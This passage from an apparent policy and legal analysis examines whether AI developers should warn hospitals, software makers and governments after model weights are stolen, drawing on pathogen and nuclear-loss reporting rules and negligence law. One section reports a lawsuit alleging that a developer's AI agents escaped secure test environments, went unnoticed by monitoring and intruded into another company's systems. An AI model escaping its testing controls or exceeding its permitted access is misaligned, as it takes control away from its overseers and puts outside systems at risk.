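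If the developer traces the suspicious transfers to a legitimate backup, it can withdraw the warning at once. If investigators just find nothing more, the theft may still have happened, and withdrawing the warning would wrongly treat missing evidence as an all-clear. The warning could instead lapse after 30 days unless the developer renews it. When it lapses, the developer would tell recipients that it still doesn't know whether the weights were stolen.

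A more serious danger is that developers will avoid finding out whether their weights have been stolen. If a reasonable belief that they have been stolen triggers an expensive duty to warn, a company can save money by keeping few logs or ending an investigation early. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing a report after a breach, because the other side might obtain it in a lawsuit. If lawyers did the same after a suspected theft of weights, the developer would have less evidence of whether the theft had happened.

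The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and an outside auditor would check each year whether they had substantially followed their own plans. But a developer could write an undemanding plan. US rules on health data go further and treat a breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Lawmakers could apply that test to model weights and require developers to keep access logs for at least 14 months, long enough to cover an intrusion lasting nearly 400 days.

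### A notice in three stages

Because the thresholds differ, a developer can tell more people as its evidence improves. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third among their most cost-effective priorities. Such a plan could set out, before any theft, whom to tell as the evidence improves.

| Stage | Typical evidence | Who hears | What they hear |
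|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | An alarm or a strange transfer, with no innocent cause after a quick check | The government | What staff saw, what they do not know, and when they will report again |
| Probable | Several independent signs, such as unauthorised access and a matching volume of data | The limited circle, including rival developers | The estimated probability, the steps each recipient should take, and an expiry date |
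| Confirmed | Complete records of the copying, or a copy found elsewhere | The public | A short general notice, with advice |

Software makers can hear about flaws in their own products at any stage. Laboratories must already report a missing dangerous pathogen at once, so requiring a developer to report a suspicion to the government would not be unusual. In the invented case, the theft would be suspected on day 0 and probable by day 3, but might never reach the third stage. The scheme therefore needs a date, such as day 63, on which the developer decides whether to announce a theft that is still just probable.

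Waiting for confirmation is the right rule for naming a thief, but it is hard to defend as a rule for warning the limited circle. Some people would share only confirmed thefts, because a mistaken warning could damage the developer's business, disrupt hospitals for nothing and cast suspicion on an innocent country or employee. Waiting avoids most of this harm. In the example above, however, demanding 95% certainty would make sense only if the warning cost about $53 million instead of $10 million.

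The Fireworks breach shows how quickly the chance to act can pass. According to David, Fireworks found on 6 October that someone was misusing its credentials, an intruder used compromised credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber heard on 9 October and cut its connections that day. If Fireworks had called Uber on 6 October, when it could have confirmed very little, Uber might have cut the connections before the intruder reached its data.

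Another Fireworks customer, Notion, acted before it had all the facts. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that on the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after. Fireworks did not warn that customers' data might be involved until 6 November, and it confirmed the full extent on 8 November. If Notion had waited for that confirmation, it would have stayed connected for five more days. The early notice understated the problem and could not bring back what the intruders had already taken, but it was enough for Notion to know which connection to cut.

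A public notice can also be useful before an investigation ends. When Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems in July, it wrote that it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data and would contact anyone affected. Readers could tell which facts were settled. A developer could announce a probable theft in the same way, if it gave a date for the next update and kept to it.

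## What the rules for lost pathogens and nuclear material teach

American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must report a missing vial immediately, even if no one yet knows whether it was stolen or miscounted. Companies and hospitals that hold radioactive material have similar duties, and Ortega treats both sets of rules as models for reporting AI incidents. The rules get news of a possible theft to the government quickly. They do less for people outside government, and they work partly because vials and metal capsules are physical objects.

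### When a vial goes missing

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a select agent must immediately tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. It must also tell the police or the FBI.

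eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists what the first call or email must cover: the agent and strain, roughly how much is missing, roughly when it disappeared, the room it came from, and which police forces the laboratory has told or will tell. The laboratory then has seven days to send in APHIS/CDC Form 3, which gives a fuller account. It must report even if it has already found the material or knows who took it. Accidental releases, such as a spill or a needlestick, require the same immediate call to CDC or APHIS, but not a call to the police.

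The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and APHIS run together, received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of theft in 2024. Official documents in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs* list 13 losses, 219 releases and no thefts for 2019, and eight losses and 193 releases for 2018.

Nearly all the losses turn out to be harmless. In 2024, one laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. The FBI found no link to a crime in any of the eight losses from 2018. None of these 17 losses was linked to theft, but the sample is small. If one loss in six were a theft, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 17 innocent ones in a row.

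If warnings to hundreds of hospitals had a record like this, the hospitals would soon stop believing them. Reports to officials can still be justified with such a record, since in the earlier calculation a 2% chance of a real theft was enough.

The select agent rule does not require the laboratory to tell nearby hospitals, other laboratories or the public. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that Congress is told the number and kind of reports once a year. The program also publishes national totals. This is close to government-only notice, except that CDC is a public health body and can itself tell doctors which symptoms to look for. Under both House bills, a report of stolen weights would go to the Commerce Department, which would probably have to involve another agency before a hospital's security team heard anything.

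A 1979 accident shows why doctors need to be told about a release. That April, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, and 68 people died within six weeks, according to the figures Ortega cites. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Local doctors identified anthrax from autopsies about a week after the release. It is unclear when the laboratory's staff realised what had happened, but a prompt call naming the disease would have told hospitals which drugs to give. A developer whose stolen model "helps with pathogen work" could only give hospitals a much less specific warning.

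### The scientist who reported missing plague

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, an infectious disease specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria had disappeared from his laboratory. About 60 FBI agents went to Lubbock, little more than a year after someone had mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Within days Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, and the FBI arrested him for lying about them. He later withdrew the statement and said agents had pressured him into it. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

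Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges against Butler. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Most of these concerned payments from drug companies that the university said it was owed a share of, and three were for shipping plague samples to Tanzania without the proper permit. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

The FBI had good reason to respond quickly to missing plague samples, and the authorities soon told the public that they saw no danger. But a scientist who found samples missing the following year could reasonably have concluded that reporting the loss might lead investigators to go through everything else. The heads of two national science academies wrote to the attorney general that the case might discourage researchers from doing this kind of work at all.

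Laboratories have kept reporting losses since then, so the case did not stop them. They also have less choice than an AI developer would, because officials can inspect a laboratory without notice and copy its records. In 2024 officials carried out 196 inspections across 230 registered organisations. A laboratory that hides a discrepancy therefore runs a real risk of being caught. A developer could evade a duty to report stolen weights much more easily if no outsider ever checked its access logs.

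The legal protection that Moran's bill would give to reports would not have helped Butler much, since most of his convictions rested on contracts and payments that the investigation uncovered, not on his report. Full immunity would go too far, because it would let a careless developer escape the consequences of poor security by reporting a theft. A better incentive is to punish concealment much more heavily than the security lapse.

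### Deadlines that depend on the danger

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which shares regulation of civilian radioactive material with the states, sets different reporting deadlines for different materials. eCFR's *Subpart B—General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* sets the strictest deadlines, which apply to uranium and plutonium that could be used in a weapon. eCFR's *Reporting of events* covers dangerous shipments, and eCFR's *Subpart M—Reports* contains the general rule.

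| What is missing | Who must hear first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium, if the site holds a gram or more | NRC | 1 hour |
| A shipment in category 1, the most dangerous | NRC and local police | 1 hour |
| A shipment in category 2 | NRC | 4 hours |
| At least 1,000 times the listed quantity of another material, if people outside the site might be exposed | NRC | Immediately |
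| More than 10 times the listed quantity | NRC | 30 days, if still missing |

The listed quantity depends on how harmful the material is. The quantity for cobalt-60, which is used in cancer treatment, is one microcurie, so a loss of 1,000 microcuries can require an immediate call. Shippers must also report attempted thefts and suspicious activity related to shipments in the top two categories.

A written report follows the call within 30 days. It must cover how the loss happened, what the holder is doing to recover the material and how it will prevent another loss. Anyone who may have received a dose is named in a separate part that officials can detach before passing on the rest. A developer could lay out a theft report in the same way, with the server addresses and the suspected thief's identity on pages that officials can remove before sending the rest to a hospital or an ISAC.

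The NRC also posts short notices of such events on its website, although it can withhold details for security reasons. Anyone can read there, for example, that a thief has taken a builder's soil gauge from a parked truck. Pathogen laboratories face much less public disclosure. Publicizing a theft like this is fairly safe because a single gauge would be of little use to a terrorist.

Another NRC rule comes closer to a duty to warn. When a licensee must report that an identified worker or member of the public has received too high a radiation dose, it must also give that person the dose figures, no later than it sends them to the NRC. The person does not have to wait for an official to decide whether to tell them.

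This rule covers people who have already been exposed and whose names the licensee knows. After a weight theft, the developer cannot list the hospitals the thief will attack, but it can list the companies whose software its model has found flaws in. A similar rule could require the developer to tell those companies no later than it tells the government.

### What countries tell one another

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run the Incident and Trafficking Database since 1995. Participating countries voluntarily report nuclear and other radioactive material that has been stolen, lost, smuggled or found where it should not be. Each country appoints a contact, who can see recent incident reports, quarterly bulletins and analyses on a restricted website, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023). The contacts can share the agency's analyses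 with other officials in their country who need to know.

The public mostly sees totals. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. About 8% were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably were not, and the intent behind the rest is unknown. In *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015*, Pashby (2026) needed Home Office figures to show how many of these were British, although the government had already sent the same information to the IAEA.

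A similar database for stolen weights could be used to warn countries that would never hear from an American ISAC. But the nuclear database is a poor way to raise an alarm. In one recent year, only 32 of the 145 participating countries reported anything, according to the IAEA, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the others had nothing to report.

It would also be harder to choose the members of an AI database. Most governments want to catch a gang that smuggles caesium, so they can share details fairly safely. If a state's intelligence service has stolen a model, it could learn what the victim knows from a database open to all governments. Publishing only totals would not hide much either. Countries report roughly 180 nuclear incidents each year, so a single loss is hard to pick out from the total, but a first annual total of one stolen frontier model would draw wide press attention to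 that theft.

A country that reports to the database still has duties under other agreements, one of which does require warnings to potential victims. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted that September, obliges a country to notify at once any state that fallout from such an accident may physically affect. Wind and distance help identify those states. A stolen model could be used against a computer anywhere, so the same principle would require warning a very large number of potential victims.

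### Mexico's stolen cobalt

Early on 2 December 2013, armed men at a petrol station near Mexico City stole a truck that was taking an old radiotherapy source from a hospital in Tijuana to a waste store. The source contained about 3,000 curies of cobalt-60, three million times the amount whose loss can require an immediate call to the NRC.

The thieves probably wanted the truck. Mexican authorities announced the theft partly to warn the thieves that opening the container could kill them. On 4 December searchers found the radioactive source, already removed from its shielding, in a field near the town of Hueypoxtla. Police closed off the area, and doctors examined several people for signs of radiation exposure.

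The warning gave people nearby a reason to keep away, although it evidently did not stop whoever opened the container. It is hard to judge how much the warning helped the search, because radiation detectors can also pick up unshielded cobalt-60.

An earlier theft shows what can happen without a warning. In September 1987, two scavengers took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil. The authorities did not know for about two weeks, while families handled the glowing powder and passed it around. Four people died and 249 were contaminated.

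The reasons for announcing a theft of radioactive material apply only weakly to stolen weights. Warning people to stay away from a radioactive object can save lives, and staying away takes almost no effort. Hospitals cannot simply avoid a stolen model, and the work that might protect them takes weeks. The file also poses no physical danger to the thief, so there is no reason to warn thieves for their own safety.

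Publicizing a theft of model weights is less risky in one respect, though. An announcement could tell an ignorant truck thief that the cargo is worth selling to a terrorist, but someone who has spent three weeks copying a frontier model already knows what it is.

### Where files differ from vials and metal

Laboratories notice missing vials because they must keep a current inventory of everything in long-term storage. Companies that hold the most dangerous radioactive sources must report each transfer by the next business day and check their stock against a national register every January. An annual count of model weights would reveal very little, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place.

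An inventory count can miss the theft of a pathogen, because a thief can take a drop from a vial, leave the vial in the freezer and grow more. The FBI traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to a flask at an army laboratory by its genetic markers, not by a gap in an inventory. Model weights are more like a pathogen than like cobalt in this respect, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

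The more useful requirement for AI is to keep records of access. Pathogen laboratories must record who entered the area, who took a sample out of storage and when it came back, and must keep those records for three years. A developer could keep equivalent records of every person and program that reads the weights. It could also register each authorised copy, so that investigators would know which machines to examine first.

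Stolen radioactive material can be recovered, though often it is not. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. Almost 55% took place during transport, and in more than 59% of those cases nobody has recovered the material, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That comes to well over 200 cases. Recovering a stolen capsule ends the danger from it, but finding one copy of a stolen model does not show whether others exist. The hope of recovery is therefore a much weaker reason to keep a theft of model weights quiet.

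The NRC's tiers would also need adjusting for AI. Setting deadlines by quantity makes sense for radioactive material, because half of a cobalt source is about half as radioactive as the whole. But a thief with half of a model's weights does not have a working model, while a complete copy of even a small model could be very dangerous if it has a hazardous capability. Tiers for AI should therefore depend on what the model can do, as Moran's bill would allow, and not on file size.

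The longer deadlines would be a mistake for stolen weights. Cobalt-60 loses about 1% of its radioactivity in 30 days, so a month's delay in reporting a minor case changes little. If a stolen model's advantage lasts 195 days, the same delay uses up 15% of the time in which a warning could help.

### What a rule for model weights could borrow

Both sets of rules require a missing vial or shipment to be reported even if no one has been hurt, and this is the most valuable feature to copy. Under the three state laws, the theft of weights is not reportable in itself. If legislators think a missing vial of plague is dangerous enough to report on discovery, it is hard to see why the theft of a model that gives real help with pathogen work should be treated differently.

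Legislators could also copy the practice of naming who receives reports. The NRC publishes the telephone number of a 24-hour operations centre. Services Australia, by contrast, heard about the intrusion into its Medicare portal through a mailbox that staff checked once a day. An AI agency would also need a secure line.

Third, these rules set shorter deadlines for more dangerous material. A similar rule for AI might give a developer an hour to report the suspected theft of a model that can find unknown software flaws or help with pathogens, and 72 hours for less capable models. The first report could be as short as a laboratory's initial call, with details due within a week. As with a missing vial, the developer would not need proof of theft before reporting.

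Faster reporting to the government would achieve little by itself. In the invented case, a one-hour deadline would move the report from day 1 to day 0, but hospitals would still wait until day 63 because of the investigators' request. The laboratory rule and the NRC's rules for missing material set a deadline for the holder to report but none for officials to warn anyone else. That gap may matter less when the regulator is a public health agency or when searchers can find the missing object. For model weights, the agency that receives the report should have its own deadline, perhaps three days, to decide which defenders to warn and to give its reasons in writing if it warns none.

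## Whether a developer can be liable for staying silent

If neither the developer nor an official warns a hospital about stolen weights, the hospital may learn of the theft only after an attack. The hospital, or the families of its patients, could then sue the developer. The risk of a lawsuit might persuade a developer to warn people even where no statute requires it. But no American court appears to have decided such a case, and the hospital would have a poor chance of winning under existing law.

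### What a negligence claim has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach caused harm, and that courts compensate that kind of harm. They must show that each of these is more likely than not to be true.

When someone acts carelessly, there is rarely any doubt that they owed a duty of care. A driver, for example, owes reasonable care to everyone else on the road. A duty is harder to establish when someone stays silent. American courts generally do not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime, even if one phone call would be enough. Vermont is one of the few states that penalise people who fail to help someone in grave danger, and its maximum fine is $100.

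The California Supreme Court restated the rule in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case brought by athletes whose coach had abused them. Someone who sues over a third party's crime must first show that the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or that it helped create the danger. Even then, a court may refuse to impose a duty after considering how foreseeable the harm was, how heavy the burden would be and other policy factors.

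A hospital could also claim that the developer guarded the weights badly. A developer that warned everyone could still face this claim, because it does not depend on silence.

### Tarasoff and the unnamed victim

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, revealed that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Hospital staff told the campus police, who detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in 1969. California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that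 only permit therapists to act.

The court in *Tarasoff* let the parents' claim against the therapists go ahead even though the police had been told, which had not protected their daughter. A developer that reported a theft to the Commerce Department and did nothing more could face the same criticism. But the developer would have to owe a duty to a victim such as a hospital, and the *Tarasoff* rule depends on the therapist's relationship with the patient. A developer has no comparable relationship with an intruder.

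The lack of a named victim is another obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender to his mother's custody, although he had said that he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if he got out. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or the offender's mother, because he had threatened no particular child. The court also doubted that general warnings would add much protection, because the public would receive so many about released offenders.

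A hospital in the invented case is in much the same position as the parents in *Thompson*. The intruder has threatened nobody, and the developer can't tell which of thousands of hospitals might be harmed. Software makers have a better argument, because the developer's tests identified which of their products have flaws. But the people most likely to suffer physical harm are the software makers' customers, whom the developer still could not name.

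### Whether the developer created the danger

A hospital's more promising argument relies on the rule that someone who creates a risk must act to reduce it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American law, states that a person who realises their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The duty can arise even if the person acted carefully at the time. For example, a driver whose lorry sheds its load should put out a warning sign even if the driver was not at fault.

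The developer is hardly a bystander, because it trained the model, discovered that it could break into widely used software, and kept it on a network that an intruder could reach. Pennsylvania's supreme court used similar reasoning in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after thieves stole the personal data of 62,000 employees of a medical group. The court held that the employer had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it on an internet-connected computer without adequate protection, and that the thieves' crime did not remove the employer's duty.

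But those employees had given their data to the defendant, whereas most hospitals will have had no dealings with the developer. A court might also hesitate to recognise a duty to every organisation that uses a computer, because one theft could then bankrupt a developer. It could limit the duty to people the developer could usefully warn, but judges would have little precedent for drawing that line.

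The type of harm matters too. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage sue in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove their customers out of the area. A hospital's claim could fail for the same reason if it lost only revenue while its computers were down, even if it proved every other part of its claim. The family of a patient who died during the disruption would have a stronger claim.

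### Dangers discovered after a sale

Manufacturers sometimes have to warn about dangers they discover after selling a product. General Motors learned in the 1950s that the brakes on some Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair the cars but did not tell the owners. A mechanic at one dealership then forgot that a car's brakes had failed, drove it, and injured another mechanic. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), Michigan's supreme court held that the company should have warned owners promptly. The company was not excused by the first mechanic's mistake or by the fact that the injured man had not bought the car.

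In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, set out four conditions for a seller's duty to warn of a product's risks after the sale. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify people who should be warned and are probably unaware of the risk. It must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on. The danger must also be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

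The rule's four conditions are sensible ones to apply to a theft of weights. The hypothetical developer could meet all four for software makers and DNA-synthesis firms, and perhaps for hospitals that belong to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), but would have trouble meeting them for a clinic with no security staff. However, the rule applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and this developer has neither released its model nor made the thief a customer. Courts also have not settled when an AI model counts as a product. For these reasons, the claim would probably fail before a court reached the four conditions.

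### Stolen bulldozers, guns and dynamite

Courts have had more experience with dangerous objects that thieves stole and misused. When a thief takes a car with the keys left inside and drives it badly, California courts have usually refused to hold the owner liable. They made an exception in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955) because the owners of an unlocked bulldozer should have foreseen that it would attract people who could not control it. Drunken young men had started the bulldozer, could not stop it and jumped off. It went through a house and seriously injured the people inside.

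With guns and explosives, courts have disagreed mainly about whether the thief's crime breaks the chain of causation:

- Massachusetts's highest court held in *Jupin v. Kask* (2006) that a homeowner had to take reasonable care to secure guns stored in her house. A man with a history of violence and mental illness had taken one and killed a police officer.
- Montana's supreme court also recognised a duty to store guns safely, in *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996). But it held that the theft of a gun from an unlocked truck, followed by a boy's reckless handling of it, relieved the owner of liability for another boy's death.
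- Indiana's supreme court rejected a claim in *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), after a man stole dynamite, took it more than 100 miles and bombed a house about three weeks later.
- Alaska's supreme court held an explosives company liable in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), when thieves blew up its storage building to hide what they had taken. It held that storing explosives was so dangerous that the company had to pay even if it had been careful.

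The Indiana case seems closest to the hypothetical, because the thief took the weapon away and used it weeks later against someone the owner had never heard of, whereas in the Alaska case the explosives went off where they were stored. However, frontier developers have less excuse for being surprised than a quarry company had in 1981, since RAND and others have warned them for years that nation-states want their weights.

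Most of these cases concern careless storage before a theft, not silence after it. Federal law addresses silence more directly. Anyone who discovers a theft of explosives from their stock must tell the authorities within 24 hours, and licensed gun dealers must report a missing gun within 48 hours. Missing such a deadline can help show carelessness, but a hospital would still have to prove that a report to officials would have led to a warning.

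### Why causation is the main obstacle

If a court accepts that the developer owed the hospital a warning, the thief's crime might matter less than it did in Indiana, because a duty to warn of a crime would be pointless if the crime always excused the failure to warn. The hospital's bigger problem is proving what would have happened if the developer had warned it.

Many claims would fail on timing alone. If the attack came on day 40, a hospital that needs 90 days to prepare could not have finished in time, even with a warning on day 3. The hospital would have to show that partial preparation would have been enough to protect it.

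The hospital must also prove that the attacker used the stolen model, as the attack code might have come from an open model or a skilled person. It must then prove that it would have acted on a warning, which is difficult because many organisations don't act on the warnings they receive. Courts in some states presume that people would have followed a product warning if they had been given one, but California courts generally do not. Finally, the hospital must prove that the preparations it would have made would probably have prevented the damage.

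Suppose there is a 70% chance that the attacker used the stolen model, an 80% chance that the hospital, if warned, would have prepared in time, and a 50% chance that its preparations would have worked. If these chances are independent, the chance that a warning would have prevented the harm is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28%. Juries do not normally multiply probabilities like this, but 28% is well short of "more likely than not".

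In some states, patients whose doctors carelessly reduce their chance of recovery can claim part of their loss, even if they probably would not have recovered with proper care. Under a similar rule, the hospital could recover 28% of its losses, which would give developers some reason to warn even when no single victim can prove causation. A California appeals court rejected the rule for medical cases in 1991, so state legislators would probably have to create it for stolen weights.

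Silence is easier to defend than a misleading statement. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers wrote glowing references for a school administrator and left out complaints of sexual misconduct. A pupil at his next school said he had molested her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the employers, although it would not have required them to disclose the complaints if they had written nothing. A developer that told hospitals an intrusion was minor while suspecting that a dangerous model had been stolen could therefore face a stronger claim than one that kept quiet. The rule discourages incomplete warnings like RSA's, but cautious lawyers may conclude that sending nothing is safer.

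### California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over its agents' July intrusion into Hugging Face. The suit tests what a state can do without a rule written for AI incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. One bans unfair competition, including deceptive business practices, and the other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or similar rights.

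The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to provide details of all these incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

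The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and these allegations remain unproved. It mainly concerns how OpenAI controlled its models, so even a complete win for the state would not establish that developers must warn hospitals about a theft. But it could show that courts will treat unsafe AI development as a public nuisance. If weights were stolen, a state could then seek protection from future harm without proving which hospital would have been saved, and a judge might order the developer to warn defenders as part of the remedy.

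The closest large precedent concerned lead paint. In 2017, a California appeals court ruled that three companies had to help pay for making older homes safe. The court relied on evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. A developer does not promote the theft of its model, so the state would need another way to show that the developer was responsible.

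The deception claim is easier to apply to stolen weights. If a developer kept advertising that its weights were secure after it had good evidence of a theft, the state could argue that those statements misled the public. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. These penalties would discourage false reassurance, though a developer that had made few promises about security would face less risk of liability.

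### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, deal more directly with a failure to warn. OpenAI suspended Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged her messages. Lior explains that the company decided not to tell the police because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. In February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

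By September, the victims' legal action against OpenAI had grown to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The victims allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting Van Rootselaar to the police. British Columbia then also sued OpenAI for negligence and unsafe product design, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

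OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The latest reported ruling concerns evidence. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, allowing only narrow redactions, for example of instructions for making weapons (Owen (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge*).

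If the suits stay in California, the court could decide whether an AI company that knows a user is dangerous has a duty to people outside the company, and whether that duty exists only if the company can identify the victims. A ruling for the victims would weaken the argument that developers have no duty to strangers. But OpenAI could identify and report its account holder, while the hypothetical developer doesn't know who the intruder is or where an attack will happen. A ruling based on OpenAI's relationship with its user would therefore help a hospital very little.

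A move to Canada would not necessarily help OpenAI. In *Jane Doe v. Metropolitan Toronto* (1998), an Ontario judge held the police liable for failing to warn women about a serial rapist who climbed balconies in one neighbourhood. The police had kept quiet partly because they thought the women would panic and the rapist would flee. The investigators in the invented case have a similar reason for wanting 60 days of silence. But the women at risk were a small group that the police could describe fairly precisely, and courts may expect more of a police force than of a company.

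### When the government asks for silence

A developer that kept quiet at the investigators' request would argue that it acted reasonably. A jury might well agree, at least about the period when the investigators had a realistic chance of seizing the servers. But the request does not give the developer immunity. Its case would be weaker if it never asked for the request in writing, never told the investigators what the model could do, withheld even the software flaws from the companies that could fix them, or stayed silent after the 60 days ended.

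If an agency gives the developer classified information, such as a spy's report on who has the weights, passing it on could be a crime, and a court would not expect the developer to commit one. But information the developer found itself, such as in its own logs, does not ordinarily become secret just because the government asks about it.

Government secrecy could also decide the lawsuit. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three men killed in a bomber crash. Only the government can claim this state secrets privilege, but it can do so even in a suit between private parties. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a case against a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA move prisoners, because continuing it would have risked revealing state secrets.

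If the only proof that an attacker used the stolen model came from an intelligence source, the privilege might block that evidence and the hospital might lose its case. The privilege could also block evidence that the developer needs for its defence, and a court might then dismiss the claim. A hospital harmed because officials asked the developer to stay silent could therefore be unable to hold anyone accountable.

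### Whether the threat of a lawsuit produces warnings

People who favour liability argue that a company will warn others if silence costs it more, but the expected liability may be too small. In the earlier example, warning a limited circle on day 3 averts $62 million of harm. Suppose the warning costs the developer $5 million. If courts made it pay for the harm that a warning would have prevented, it would save money by warning once the chance of having to pay exceeded about 8%. But if victims had a 30% chance each of discovering the theft, establishing a duty and proving causation, the chance of having to pay would be only 2.7%. The developer would then expect to pay about $1.7 million for staying silent, less than the cost of warning, so it would not warn.

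A warning can also invite lawsuits, because hospitals can sue over the security failure only if they learn of the theft. Federal courts do not let juries treat a safety measure taken after an injury as proof of negligence, but this rule probably would not cover a theft warning, which comes before the attack that injures the hospital.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, still a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is meant to reduce the legal risk of reporting. Nobody could use a report in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or penalise that developer. The same protection from lawsuits would cover material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Victims could still sue over the theft itself if they proved it with independent information, and officials could use a report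 to check whether the developer had met its reporting duties.

This is a fairly good compromise, because the original logs and emails would remain available as evidence. But under the "sole purpose" condition, a memo that engineers wrote both for the Commerce Department and to help their colleagues contain the theft might lose its protection. Lawyers could respond by keeping the report separate from the technical work, which would make the report less useful to everyone. Congress could give similar protection to a warning sent to defenders, so that a developer would not be penalised for telling a hospital what it had already told the government.

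The argument against liability is that it encourages companies to write less down. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues describe lawyers discouraging written reports after breaches, which suggests that some companies already do this. The Tumbler Ridge suits could encourage it further. OpenAI's staff reviewed a flagged account, and some reportedly wanted to call the police. If they had not reviewed it, the province would have had no rejected recommendation to cite. Lior recognises this danger and expects courts to reject deliberate blindness when a company has clear evidence of serious harm. But it is harder for courts to punish a company for never creating records than for destroying them.

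Liability for silence seems likely to encourage warnings only if lawmakers also require developers to keep access logs and investigate suspicious transfers. Otherwise, the threat of larger damages could discourage developers from doing either, making thefts harder to discover. Lawmakers could also give a partial defence to developers that warn the right people promptly. Ohio already gives companies a defence against some data-breach claims if they follow a recognised security programme.

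### The moral case for a warning

A developer can have a moral duty to warn even if no court would enforce it. The developer chose to build a model with hazardous capabilities and expected to profit from it. Hospitals and their patients had no say in this, and they cannot find out about the theft on their own. Warning the people who need to prepare would burden the developer little compared with the harm they face. Someone who accidentally lets a dangerous animal out should tell the neighbours, even if no one could later prove that a particular neighbour would have locked the door.

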